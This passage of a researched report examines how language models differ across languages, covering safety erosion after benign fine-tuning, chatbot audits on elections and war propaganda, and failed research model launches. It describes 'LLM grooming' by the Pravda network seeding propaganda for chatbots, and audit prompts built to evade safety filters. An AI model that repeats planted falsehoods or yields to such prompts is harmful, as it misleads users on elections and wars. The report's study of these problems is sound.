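Three of the four copies became less safe in both languages. The fourth, the Hindi version of Llama, complied with more requests in English but fewer in Hindi. Training in English raised Gemma's compliance with English requests from 30.2% to 65.5%, so the problem also occurs in English.

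These results come from strong training settings. With gentler settings, the Portuguese version of Gemma complied with 36.8% of English requests, only slightly more than before, but its compliance in Portuguese more than doubled, to 42.5%. The contrast was even clearer in a larger Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. After training in other languages, it generally complied with fewer English requests but more requests in the language of its training. In Portuguese, its compliance rate rose fourfold. A developer who tested that model only in English might have concluded that it had become safer.

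Hawkins and colleagues also gave the models a short exam of general ability, and changes in their scores had no consistent relationship with changes in how often they complied with harmful requests. After training, one Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests but also answered fewer harmless ones, so it may simply have become worse at answering questions.

The study has some weaknesses. The models had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally changed less. The researchers also machine-translated the answers into English before another model graded them. The Irish results are particularly uncertain, because reviewers found that 17% of sampled Irish training examples were inaccurate translations. Even so, the experiment shows that a small amount of harmless training can change how a model responds to dangerous requests, and that the change can differ by language.

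### Ukrainian and Russian models on the war

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested whether a model trained for Ukrainian speakers is less likely to accept Russian claims about the war. They compared Gemma 3 12B with three models built on it. Lapa and MamayLM had received further training for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian.

The researchers chose ten Russian narratives, such as that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime" and that Ukrainians and Russians are one people. For each, they wrote an opposing position that agreed with the internationally recognised record, and told each model to divide 100% between the two. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, using two formats. In the longer one, they told the model to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments, while the shorter one was conversational. The table shows the average support each model gave the factual position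 when asked in Russian with the longer format.

| Model | Further training for | Support for the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 70.0% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78.0% |

Lapa's answers favoured the Russian narrative on six of the ten questions. On the "Nazi regime" question, its answer gave the factual position 30%, compared with 95% in Saiga's. Both answers mentioned Ukraine's democratic institutions and the poor election results of its far right, but Saiga's called the opposing claims propaganda, while Lapa's treated them as legitimate historical arguments.

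The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one most, which Kamińska and Klynina call a "Fine-Tuning Paradox". The evidence for a general paradox is weak, because the two Ukrainian-oriented models had very different results. One did much worse than Gemma, but MamayLM, which its Bulgarian developers built for Ukraine, did better than Gemma and scored only half a point below Saiga. This is good evidence that a model's intended audience doesn't reveal its political slant, but not that Ukrainian training makes models favour Russia.

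Lapa was weakest in Russian, but it was also weak in English and Ukrainian. With the longer format, its support for the factual position was 9.5 percentage points below the four-model average in English, 12 below in Ukrainian and 18.5 below in Russian. Saiga's support was 5.5, 7 and 9 points above the average, respectively. Lapa's low scores pull down the average, which makes the other models look better against it. Compared directly with Gemma in Russian, Lapa was 19.5 points lower and Saiga 8 points higher.

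The researchers suggest that Lapa's training included little political history, so it relied on what Gemma had learned from Russian text. But Gemma itself scored 70% in Russian, so this can't be the whole explanation. Lapa's further training must have changed something, perhaps by weakening behavior Gemma learned in post-training. The researchers also suggest that Saiga learned from Russian texts that rebut the propaganda. Testing either idea would require examining the training data closely.

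Results also depended heavily on the question format. In Russian, Gemma gave 75% to the position that Ukrainians are a distinct nation when the question was conversational, but only 35% when Gemma had to rank arguments, even though it wrote in the latter answer that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger. The percentage was therefore a poor guide to what a reader would have learned from the answer. MamayLM was 8.5 points above the four-model average with the longer Russian format but slightly below it with the conversational one.

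The study also covers only one war and one family of models. Each model gave the same percentages all five times it was asked a question, but the researchers had turned off the randomness in its answers, so this does not show that the scores would hold if the wording changed.

The models agreed more on well-documented events. In Russian, with the longer format, all four gave 75% to the factual position on the annexation of Crimea. Even Lapa never went below 60% on atrocities such as the killings in Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina think extensive legal and forensic documentation in the training text made these answers more stable. If so, adding reliable sources on a disputed event might help more than adding large amounts of general text in the language.

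### Teaching a model to use its English knowledge

Other researchers have trained models specifically to carry facts from one language to another. In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B information about Singapore in English only, then asked questions about the country in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts accepted an answer only if it was complete and contained no factual errors.

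Their method has two stages. In the first, the model learns to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. Let s be the similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and r₁, r₂ and so on its similarities to the other translations in the same batch. The training reduces

−log[e^(s/τ) ÷ (e^(s/τ) + e^(r₁/τ) + e^(r₂/τ) + …)],

where τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are two other translations. If all three similarities are 0.7, the model cannot tell which translation is the right one, and the result is log 3, or about 1.10. If the right translation scores 0.9 and the others 0.5, the result falls to about 0.04. The researchers began with 100,000 sentence pairs for each language and continued with 10,000 pairs of paragraphs.

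In the second stage, the model learns from worked examples to reason about and answer a question in English, then give the answer in the user's language. The table shows the percentage of Gemma's answers that had no errors.

| Training of Gemma 7B | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about Singapore in English | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| The same, with retrieved documents | 53% | 50% | 30% |
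| Second stage only | 48% | 55% | 38% |
| Both stages | 71% | 66% | 60% |

Llama improved by similar amounts, from 4% to 74% in Chinese, 18% to 63% in Malay and 2% to 55% in Tamil. With English facts alone, almost nothing carried over into Tamil, and most of the wrong Tamil answers were unrelated to the question. After both stages, the remaining errors in Chinese and Malay were mostly small, such as a wrong year or road name. Retrieved documents helped least in Tamil, perhaps because the model had trouble using them.

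Zheng and colleagues also compared their version of Llama 8B with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama. The smaller model gave more error-free answers in all four languages. In Tamil, the figures were 55% for the smaller model and 24% for the larger. The comparison cannot establish their conclusion that greater size does not solve the problem, because they had trained the small model on material about Singapore but not the large one. A fairer test would give both models the same facts.

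The method also did not make the languages equal. The trained Llama still gave faulty answers to 45% of the questions in Tamil, more than seven times the 6% in English.

The experiment used questions with settled answers, so it does not show how often a model reasoning in English would leave out what English sources omit when answering questions about a disputed war or election.

### When improvements spread

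Improvements made in English spread most widely when they changed something the model already shared between languages. Li and colleagues reduced the activity of neurons that respond to abuse in many languages, and Zhou and Lu removed a direction that had a similar role in all five languages they studied. Facts did not spread easily. The models in the Singapore experiment needed matched translations and practice in using English knowledge before they could give most of the answers in Tamil.

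The amount of text available in a language also affected the results, but more text did not always benefit the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that detoxification training in English carried over better to languages with more text online. Hawkins and colleagues found that, in the smallest Gemma and Llama models, training on harmless data in a high-resource language raised compliance with harmful requests in that language more than training in a low-resource one did. One possible explanation is that further training has a stronger effect, good or bad, in languages a model handles well. A model that handles a language very poorly may also fail to give a useful answer to a dangerous request.

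Transfer was weakest when the model had learned the same fact separately in several languages, and when developers relied on general training in a language to improve knowledge, political accuracy or safety. Typhoon, for example, became more fluent in Thai without learning more about Thailand, and its safeguards were weaker than those of the model it was based on. Even successful transfer often had drawbacks. Llama 3.1 stopped insulting German speakers but sometimes answered them in English.

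## Audits of chatbots in public use

In an audit, testers put a fixed set of questions to a public chatbot and grade its answers. Unlike researchers who run training experiments, they cannot alter the model, but they can test it with web search switched on. Audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a gap between languages often remains even with search, though not for every kind of question. Search should narrow the gap, because a chatbot that finds a deadline on an English page can report it in Spanish.

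### Voter questions in ten American states

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions, such as whether someone else can return a voter's ballot. Current and former election officials helped ensure that voters really ask such questions. The other five were leading questions about false or disputed claims, such as why Michigan is against cleaning its voter rolls. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the error rates they found are probably higher than the national average.

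For the ordinary questions, a language model compared each answer with the reference answer and listed possible faults. Seven analysts then graded the answers by hand. They also picked the 25 questions on which the English and Spanish grades differed most and reread all 300 answers side by side. This rereading could catch a gap the graders had exaggerated, but not one they had missed.

The table shows the percentage of complete and accurate answers. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops the researchers reported.

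| Model | English | Spanish | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61.3% | 38% | 23 |

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, had the smallest gap, but accuracy in English did not reliably predict the size of the gap. Gemini was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.5 in English but lost nearly three times as many points in Spanish. In relative terms, GPT-5.5's gap was no smaller than Muse Spark's. GPT-5.5's share of faulty answers rose from 10.7% to 18%, a factor of 1.7, while Muse Spark's rose from 38.7% to 62%, a factor of 1.6.

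Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish. Omissions account for most of the remaining difference between the languages. When asked in Spanish whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete and accurate answer 42% of the time, compared with 77% in English. The Spanish answers left out more even though they were about as long as the English ones. Some Spanish answers also translated election terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

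Other mistakes occurred in both languages. In 2026, Arizona gives voters five calendar days after an election to confirm a signature that officials could not match, but five of the six models gave the limit as five business days. A voter who trusted those answers after the 3 November election could have missed the deadline by two days.

The models sometimes left out a rule that they could state when asked about it directly. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on a mail ballot, but officials still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. The models explained this in 10 of 12 answers when asked what happens without the digits, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that models can fail to recall facts they have stored.

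The researchers conclude that the Spanish gap is unlikely to close by itself as models improve, because it comes mostly from models leaving out information they have, not from lacking it. That is plausible, but they tested only one version of each model, so they have no direct evidence about change over time.

### Why false claims produced almost no gap

On the leading questions, the models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. A language model graded these answers, and analysts who checked 5% of them judged its grades 92–100% accurate.

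An answer that denies a false claim counts as a refutation even if it leaves out half the background, whereas an answer about registering to vote fails if it leaves out one necessary step. Journalists have also debunked the best-known fraud stories many times, so chatbots have plenty to draw on. The models did worse on vaguer subjects such as ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots). Five of the six did not give a refutation when asked about it in North Carolina. However, one of the audit's questions on that subject mentions illegal ballot collection in the state's 9th District in 2018, which really happened, so a refutation was not always the right answer.

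Spanish answers also gave users less help in checking the information. In Spanish, 69% of answers to the leading questions referred users to a reliable source, compared with 81% in English. About one in six Spanish answers contained no links, compared with 3% of English answers.

### One run, through the developers' entrance

The researchers asked each question only once per model and language, and because chatbots' answers vary, a second run would have produced somewhat different scores. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), an audit of three earlier chatbots' answers about Russian disinformation, found that up to 53% of one chatbot's answers departed from its own earlier verdicts. GPT-5.5's drop in Spanish amounts to 11 answers out of 150 and could be quite different in a second run. Muse Spark's drop is larger, at 35 answers. The overall gap is unlikely to be due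 to chance, because it rests on 900 ordinary answers in each language and all six models moved the same way.

The team also queried five of the models through developer interfaces. These may not have the same instructions, filters and election safeguards as the public apps, so voters may have seen better or worse answers than the audit recorded. Meta offered no such interface, and analysts typed every question into its chatbot by hand. This difference in access makes the ranking of Meta's Muse Spark against the other models doubtful. It matters less for the gap between English and Spanish, because the team used the same method for each model's answers in both languages.

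Error rates also depend on what testers ask and how they grade. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, about three times the share of outdated or inaccurate English answers in the voter audit. The two figures don't contradict each other, because one audit covered news stories and the other voting procedures, but neither is a general error rate for chatbots on elections.

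### Persian answers about the war with Iran

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, soon after the United States went to war with Iran. Its researchers wrote eight questions that someone who had come across conspiracy theories might ask, such as whether Americans are dying for Israel. They asked each chatbot every question ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports a total of 800 answers, although these numbers give 640.

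The researchers judged the English answers better for all four chatbots. They distinguish two kinds of fault, one of which is a failure of knowledge. When asked in English about Americans dying for Israel, Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties. When asked in Persian, it described what American involvement would probably look like if a war broke out. Nothing about Persian culture could justify this factual failure.

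The other kind concerns judgement. When asked in English whether American conduct towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope, but when asked in Persian it usually discussed national interests and strategy. The Persian word is a common insult, and ADL's researchers suspect that it appeared often in the model's training data without any comment on its meaning. They acknowledge that they applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, though native speakers reviewed the questions and findings. Some of their criticisms are debatable, such as their objection to a Persian answer saying that whether Iran's government is antisemitic depends on the definition.

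ADL's researchers read the answers closely and presented selected examples, but did not score each answer. They compared the English answers with machine translations of the Persian ones, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20. This shows that the failures occurred, but not how common they were. ADL also campaigns on this subject, and its researchers chose questions likely to expose the problem.

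ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. The war had begun on 28 February, too recently to appear in a model's training text, so a chatbot could get information about it only by searching. Perhaps the chatbots searched less often when asked in Persian. The voter audit is consistent with this. Among answers to ordinary questions that cited no source, only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably not searched in these cases. If so, part of the gap between languages comes from whether the chatbot searches, which developers could correct without training a new model. Nobody has tested this by forcing a chatbot to search in both languages.

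### Seven questions about the war in Ukraine

In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes testing six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian with seven questions tied to Russian propaganda, such as whether Ukraine staged the massacre in Bucha. He ran the test for Policy Genome, a project he founded, with funding from the European Union.

The percentages are less precise than they sound because each is a share of only seven answers. DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%), for example by calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a coup. Samokhodskyi describes its English and Ukrainian answers as entirely accurate. In *Russia's war in Ukraine*, a report for Euronews, Nilsson-Julien describes most of them as fully or partly accurate, and adds that another one of the seven Russian answers (14%) contained misleading facts. Alice, a chatbot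 from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed the propaganda. Their most common fault was presenting an established fact as a matter of opinion. When asked who provoked the conflict, Grok replied that it depends on one's perspective. This case is less clear than a denial of the killings in Bucha would be, because "provoked" is a vaguer word than "invaded" and a careful historian might also want to discuss it.

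The best evidence in the test is a screen recording in which Alice, asked in English whether the massacre was staged, wrote a truthful answer and then replaced it with a refusal. The model had evidently produced the facts, so the refusal probably came from a filter acting on the finished text. Noels and colleagues also distinguished filters from post-training. Seven questions are too few to estimate how often answers differ between languages, and the project's methodology page, Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, gives the project's aim as evaluation, "not to prove intent or infer causality".

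### Chatbots against search engines

The American public broadcaster NPR obtained much more encouraging results. In July 2026 it worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one they wrote a neutral question and a question that assumed the story was true, and they put all 30 to the six chatbots most commonly used in the United States.

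Huo reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as debunking, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, assess the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

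Huo also compared the chatbots with search engines, which people might otherwise have used. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine counted as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories.

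Some of the chatbots' false answers included a warning, but only late in the text. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers in NewsGuard's tests doubled in a year, after companies had tried to improve chatbots by making them refuse less and search the web more.

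The test with NPR was only in English. In July 2026, NewsGuard published a separate audit in English and Mandarin, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), which tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. When asked neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The English figure is close to the failure rate of about a quarter in NPR's test, although the two tests used different claims and scoring. One outlet presented this level of error as surprisingly good and the other as worrying.

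Each chatbot answered only 20 of these questions per language, so a single answer moved its score by five points. Meta's rise from 10% to 25% is a change from two answers to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly better in Mandarin than in English. NewsGuard tested only ten claims, so the average gap of nine points could also have been different with other claims.

The subject mattered more than the language:

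| False claims about | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign journalists seldom cover local news in Taiwan, so Chinese state media fill the search results. But Taiwan has a free press that publishes in Mandarin, so reliable text probably existed for some of these questions. The answers must also depend on which sources a chatbot finds and relies on. In Mandarin, for example, Mistral's chatbot cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as evidence of a petition by millions of Taiwanese, but in English it found no credible evidence of one.

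Audits that count any failure to debunk a claim are harder to interpret because they include refusals to answer. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mostly because the Chinese ones declined to answer.

The differences between European languages may be smaller. In *Talking points*, another investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources that he attributed to the Russian state. The share was 20% in Spanish and Italian and 15% in French and German, a difference of three answers out of 60. The wording of the questions had a larger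 effect. The chatbots cited such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and in 24% of answers when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, and some of the questions were likely to draw Russian material. The chatbots also often used English pages regardless of the question's language, which may explain why the results were so similar across the five languages. For example, ChatGPT cited the same article from the Russian state channel RT, reposted in English on an Azerbaijani site, in answers to Spanish, Italian and German questions.

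### Did someone plant the propaganda?

A chatbot may repeat a Russian falsehood because someone put it online for chatbots to pick up, or because the chatbot found no better source. In March 2025, NewsGuard argued for the first explanation, citing evidence about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages.

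According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard infers that the articles are meant for search engines and the programs that collect training text. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had already named this tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

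NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question and a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer data voids as a different explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Data voids are topics with so little reliable text that poor sources dominate search results. The researchers put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, with four separate runs in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

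All but a few of those 34 citations came from Copilot, and most appeared in answers that rejected the claim or called it unverified. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the claim. The citations occurred almost entirely in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming should have produced such citations in answers to all kinds of questions, including those about well-known falsehoods.

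They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeat a false claim with answers that flag it. The objection to the type of prompt is strong, because a third of NewsGuard's prompts were requests from a hostile user, and its 33% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary reader would meet. The last objection is weaker. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, though one that repeats the claim with a caveat counts as misinformation.

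NewsGuard's figures also don't show where much of the repetition came from. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles, so at least 95 of those that repeated a claim had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which accounts for some of the answers without links. The rest may have drawn on the outlets that Pravda copies.

But the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found does not rule out seeding. Someone who plants a false story would expect it to surface where no reliable source covers the same subject. An invented story also creates its own void, because nobody else has written about an event that never happened. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who Russian media said had been killed in Ukraine. No such pilot existed, so a search for the name found little except the false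 report, and several chatbots repeated it. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, treats the void as the weakness and seeding as a way to exploit it. NewsGuard sells a product that protects chatbots from such claims, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking the threat seriously.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites copy and translate pro-Kremlin material of every kind. That counts against careful targeting, but not against a cruder plan to publish everything in every language and see what appears in chatbots' answers.

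Much of the confusion comes from using the word "grooming" for two different things. Miller's *AI Manipulation* separates changing a model's training data from influencing the pages that a chatbot finds during a live search. A link to an article published last week is evidence of live search, not of training. No audit described here shows that the Pravda network has changed a model's parameters, although it could. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, and developers train models on Wikipedia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of one multilingual model removed the network's sites from their training text as a precaution.

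Miller and others at the British think tank Demos tested live search by asking five models, in English, German and French, about 50 false stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the story, 16.6% endorsed it or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. OpenAI and Mistral object that Demos tested models offered to developers, one of them now retired, and not their public chatbots.

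Other audits differ on how often the Pravda sites appear. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to them in 300 answers. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) counted around 130 citations of disinformation sources on Russia and Ukraine, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. However, most of the thousands of sources cited by the assistants it tested were highly credible. Blocking the network would also have limited effect. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites.

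Data voids better explain where these falsehoods appear. There is good evidence that some people want to fill the voids, but how much of the problem they cause is unknown. The Harvard study's most important limit for understanding differences between languages is that it used only English, the language with the most reliable text. Sadeghi describes tests by other organisations in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Hundreds of English articles may cover a subject that only a handful cover in Gaelic, so a planted story has less competition there.

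### From test answers to real readers

How many people read a false answer depends on how often people ask the question and how often the chatbot gets it wrong. Audits measure only the error rate. Google objected that the questions in the test with NPR were rare and unlike normal use, and Alyukov and colleagues also think that ordinary users seldom ask anything specific enough to hit a data void. The companies have records that could settle this but do not publish them. Even errors on rare questions can reach many people. If one conversation in 10,000 touched on a planted story and the chatbot repeated the story in a quarter of those, a service with 100 million conversations a day would repeat planted stories 2,500 times a day. The voter audit is a better guide to exposure because election officials helped choose questions that voters do ask.

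An audit of a finished product also may not show why answers are worse in one language. A worse answer in Mandarin could come from state media in the training text, from post-training, from a filter, from the search results or from a failure to search. Clues such as missing links or an overwritten answer can narrow the possibilities. Separating the causes would require running the same chatbot with each part switched off in turn, which usually needs the developer's help.

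A wrong deadline harms a voter only if they believe it, act on it and don't see the right one elsewhere. Testers also ask one question and stop, whereas a real user might follow up and get the missing step, or argue until the chatbot changes its answer. To find out how many Arizonans lost their vote because of a chatbot's mistake about signatures, researchers would have to find the people who asked and check what happened to their ballots, which none of these audits did.

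## Research models put before the public: three withdrawals

The companies in those audits had built their chatbots for the public. In three other cases, people asked ordinary questions of models whose makers said they had built them for something else. Each maker then closed its model's public page.

### A Taiwanese model with China's national day

Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP), a laboratory at Taiwan's national research academy, Academia Sinica, built CKIP-Llama-2-7b to make Meta's Llama 2 better at traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that the academy gave one example of how the model could be used, which was to write analyses of people and events in the Ming and Qing dynasties. The academy called the model a partial result of individual researchers' work, not an official product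 or a Taiwanese ChatGPT.

The public could type questions into a test page or download the model. The page opened on 6 October 2023, according to Xu's article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, *环球时报记者亲测发现:台“自研”人工智能显示台湾属于中国* (2023). Xu, citing Taiwanese media, reports that the project cost NT$300,000 (roughly US$9,000).

Users soon asked the model about their own country. It gave the national day as 1 October, which is China's, instead of 10 October, and gave China's national anthem when asked about the anthem. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) adds that the model named Xi Jinping as the national leader and two Shanghai laboratories as its makers. Academia Sinica took the model offline on 9 October.

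Some of these questions named no country, and 1 October is the right answer in Hong Kong, which also uses traditional characters. But Taiwan's national academy had made this model, and Xu reports that it also answered "China" when asked directly which country Taiwan belongs to. After Xu changed a setting, the answer became "the People's Republic of China", which has never governed the island.

The researcher in charge said that the design had not anticipated questions about the anthem, the national day or the constitution, and that such programs are prone to hallucinations. The first defence is weak, because anyone who used the model for teaching in Taiwan could expect a question about the national day. According to an editorial in the Taipei Times (2023), Academia Sinica had claimed that the model could be used for teaching Chinese, customer service and question-and-answer systems.

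"Hallucination" is also a poor description. The day, the anthem and the leader were all correct for the same country, which suggests that the model had learned them from text written for readers in mainland China. If it had been guessing, its mistakes would probably not have all matched one country.

### How the mainland's answers got in

James Liao, Academia Sinica's president, said that to save time, the researcher had converted training data from simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, into traditional characters. Software can do this almost mechanically, for example by changing 国庆 (National Day) to 國慶. This gives the model many more examples for learning to write traditional characters and follow instructions in them.

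Converting simplified characters to traditional ones does not change the content, so a sentence that dates National Day to 1 October still has that date. Mainland vocabulary can also remain. The mainland word for software, 软件, becomes 軟件, but people in Taiwan write 軟體. Users of CKIP-Llama-2-7b complained about its word choice.

The conversion may have made the wrong answers more likely. Bandarkar and colleagues found that models answer more accurately when a question is in the same script as the source of the fact. The conversion put facts about the mainland into the script Taiwanese users typed their questions in. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Taiwanese model.

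Press accounts disagree about where the data came from. Global Voices names two converted datasets, "COIG-CP" and dolly-15k, and calls both mainland Chinese. The first is evidently COIG-PC, a collection of more than 3,300 language tasks. *COIG Prompt Collection* confirms that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) publishes the collection and that its core is web data from the company stardust.ai, although universities in Canada and Britain also helped. The academy does not vouch for the accuracy of the contents and tells users to check the data.

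TensorFlow's catalogue credits the second dataset, dolly-15k, to thousands of employees of Databricks, a US company. The Taiwanese researcher may have used a simplified Chinese translation of it, but Databricks staff are an unlikely source for the wrong answer about Taiwan's national day.

Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at Academia Sinica, blamed an earlier stage of training, saying the model had absorbed Chinese web content through Llama 2 (Ou and Chin, 2023, *China data slowing Taiwan’s AI efforts*). Llama 2 could have learned the date of China's national day from any ordinary Chinese page, even though it had seen almost no Chinese state media, which is why Waight and colleagues chose a Llama 2 model for their experiment. Very little of its Chinese text would have come from Taiwan. Lee later estimated that Chinese made up about 2% of the training text of OpenAI's and Meta's models, and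 that Taiwan supplied about 1% of that Chinese text, or about 0.02% of the total.

Radio Free Asia also names a second base model, Atom-7B. Llama中文社区 and AtomEcho made it by further pretraining Llama 2 on a large Chinese collection of news, encyclopaedias, books and blogs, according to their description, *Atom-7B*. If the Taiwanese researcher did build on Atom-7B, the model had learned from a great deal of Chinese text before it was trained on any of the converted data, so replacing that data with Taiwanese examples might not have been enough.

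The model probably learned its answer about the Shanghai laboratories from an example in the converted data written for a different chatbot, since ordinary web pages seldom contain a chatbot introducing itself. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train copies of the model with and without each dataset. Outsiders could not easily study even the original, because Academia Sinica had removed the downloads along with the test page.

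Leaving out all mainland text shrinks the training data, and Eric Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, told Ou and Chin that a model with too little data might hallucinate more and be less versatile. Local text is also hard to find. The withdrawal prompted an inquiry by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, and its *調查報告* ("investigation report") shows that only four of 186 government websites had waived their copyright so that developers could collect the text without asking.

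### Lucie: a demonstration presented as a national chatbot

The French company Linagora and its partners made Lucie-7B to counter the dominance of English in training data. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* that about a third of the training text was French and a third English, and that they tried to keep copyrighted material to a minimum. They published the model, the code and nearly all of the data.

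Gouvert and colleagues trained two versions of Lucie to follow instructions, but released them as demonstrations. They did not set out to build "an all-purpose chat assistant in the style of ChatGPT", and did not have the time or staff to collect the large amounts of high-quality data that post-training one requires.

The public got a different impression of Lucie. Guy (2025), in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*, reports that it launched as a chatbot on a Thursday in January 2025 and was intended as an alternative to models such as ChatGPT. A government investment programme supported it, and its logo was partly inspired by Marianne, the symbol of the French Republic. The developers' paper is dated January 2025 but appeared online in March, so few of the first visitors can have read its statement of aims.

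When asked to multiply 5 by (3 + 2), Lucie answered 17, the result of ignoring the brackets. It also described cow's eggs as a nutritious food produced by cows and said the square root of a goat was 1. The chatbot was offline by Saturday. Linagora called Lucie an academic project in its early stages and admitted that it had released the chatbot "prematurely" and should have explained its limits more clearly. "We were carried away by our own enthusiasm," the company said. It planned to test a new version in private before reopening the chatbot.

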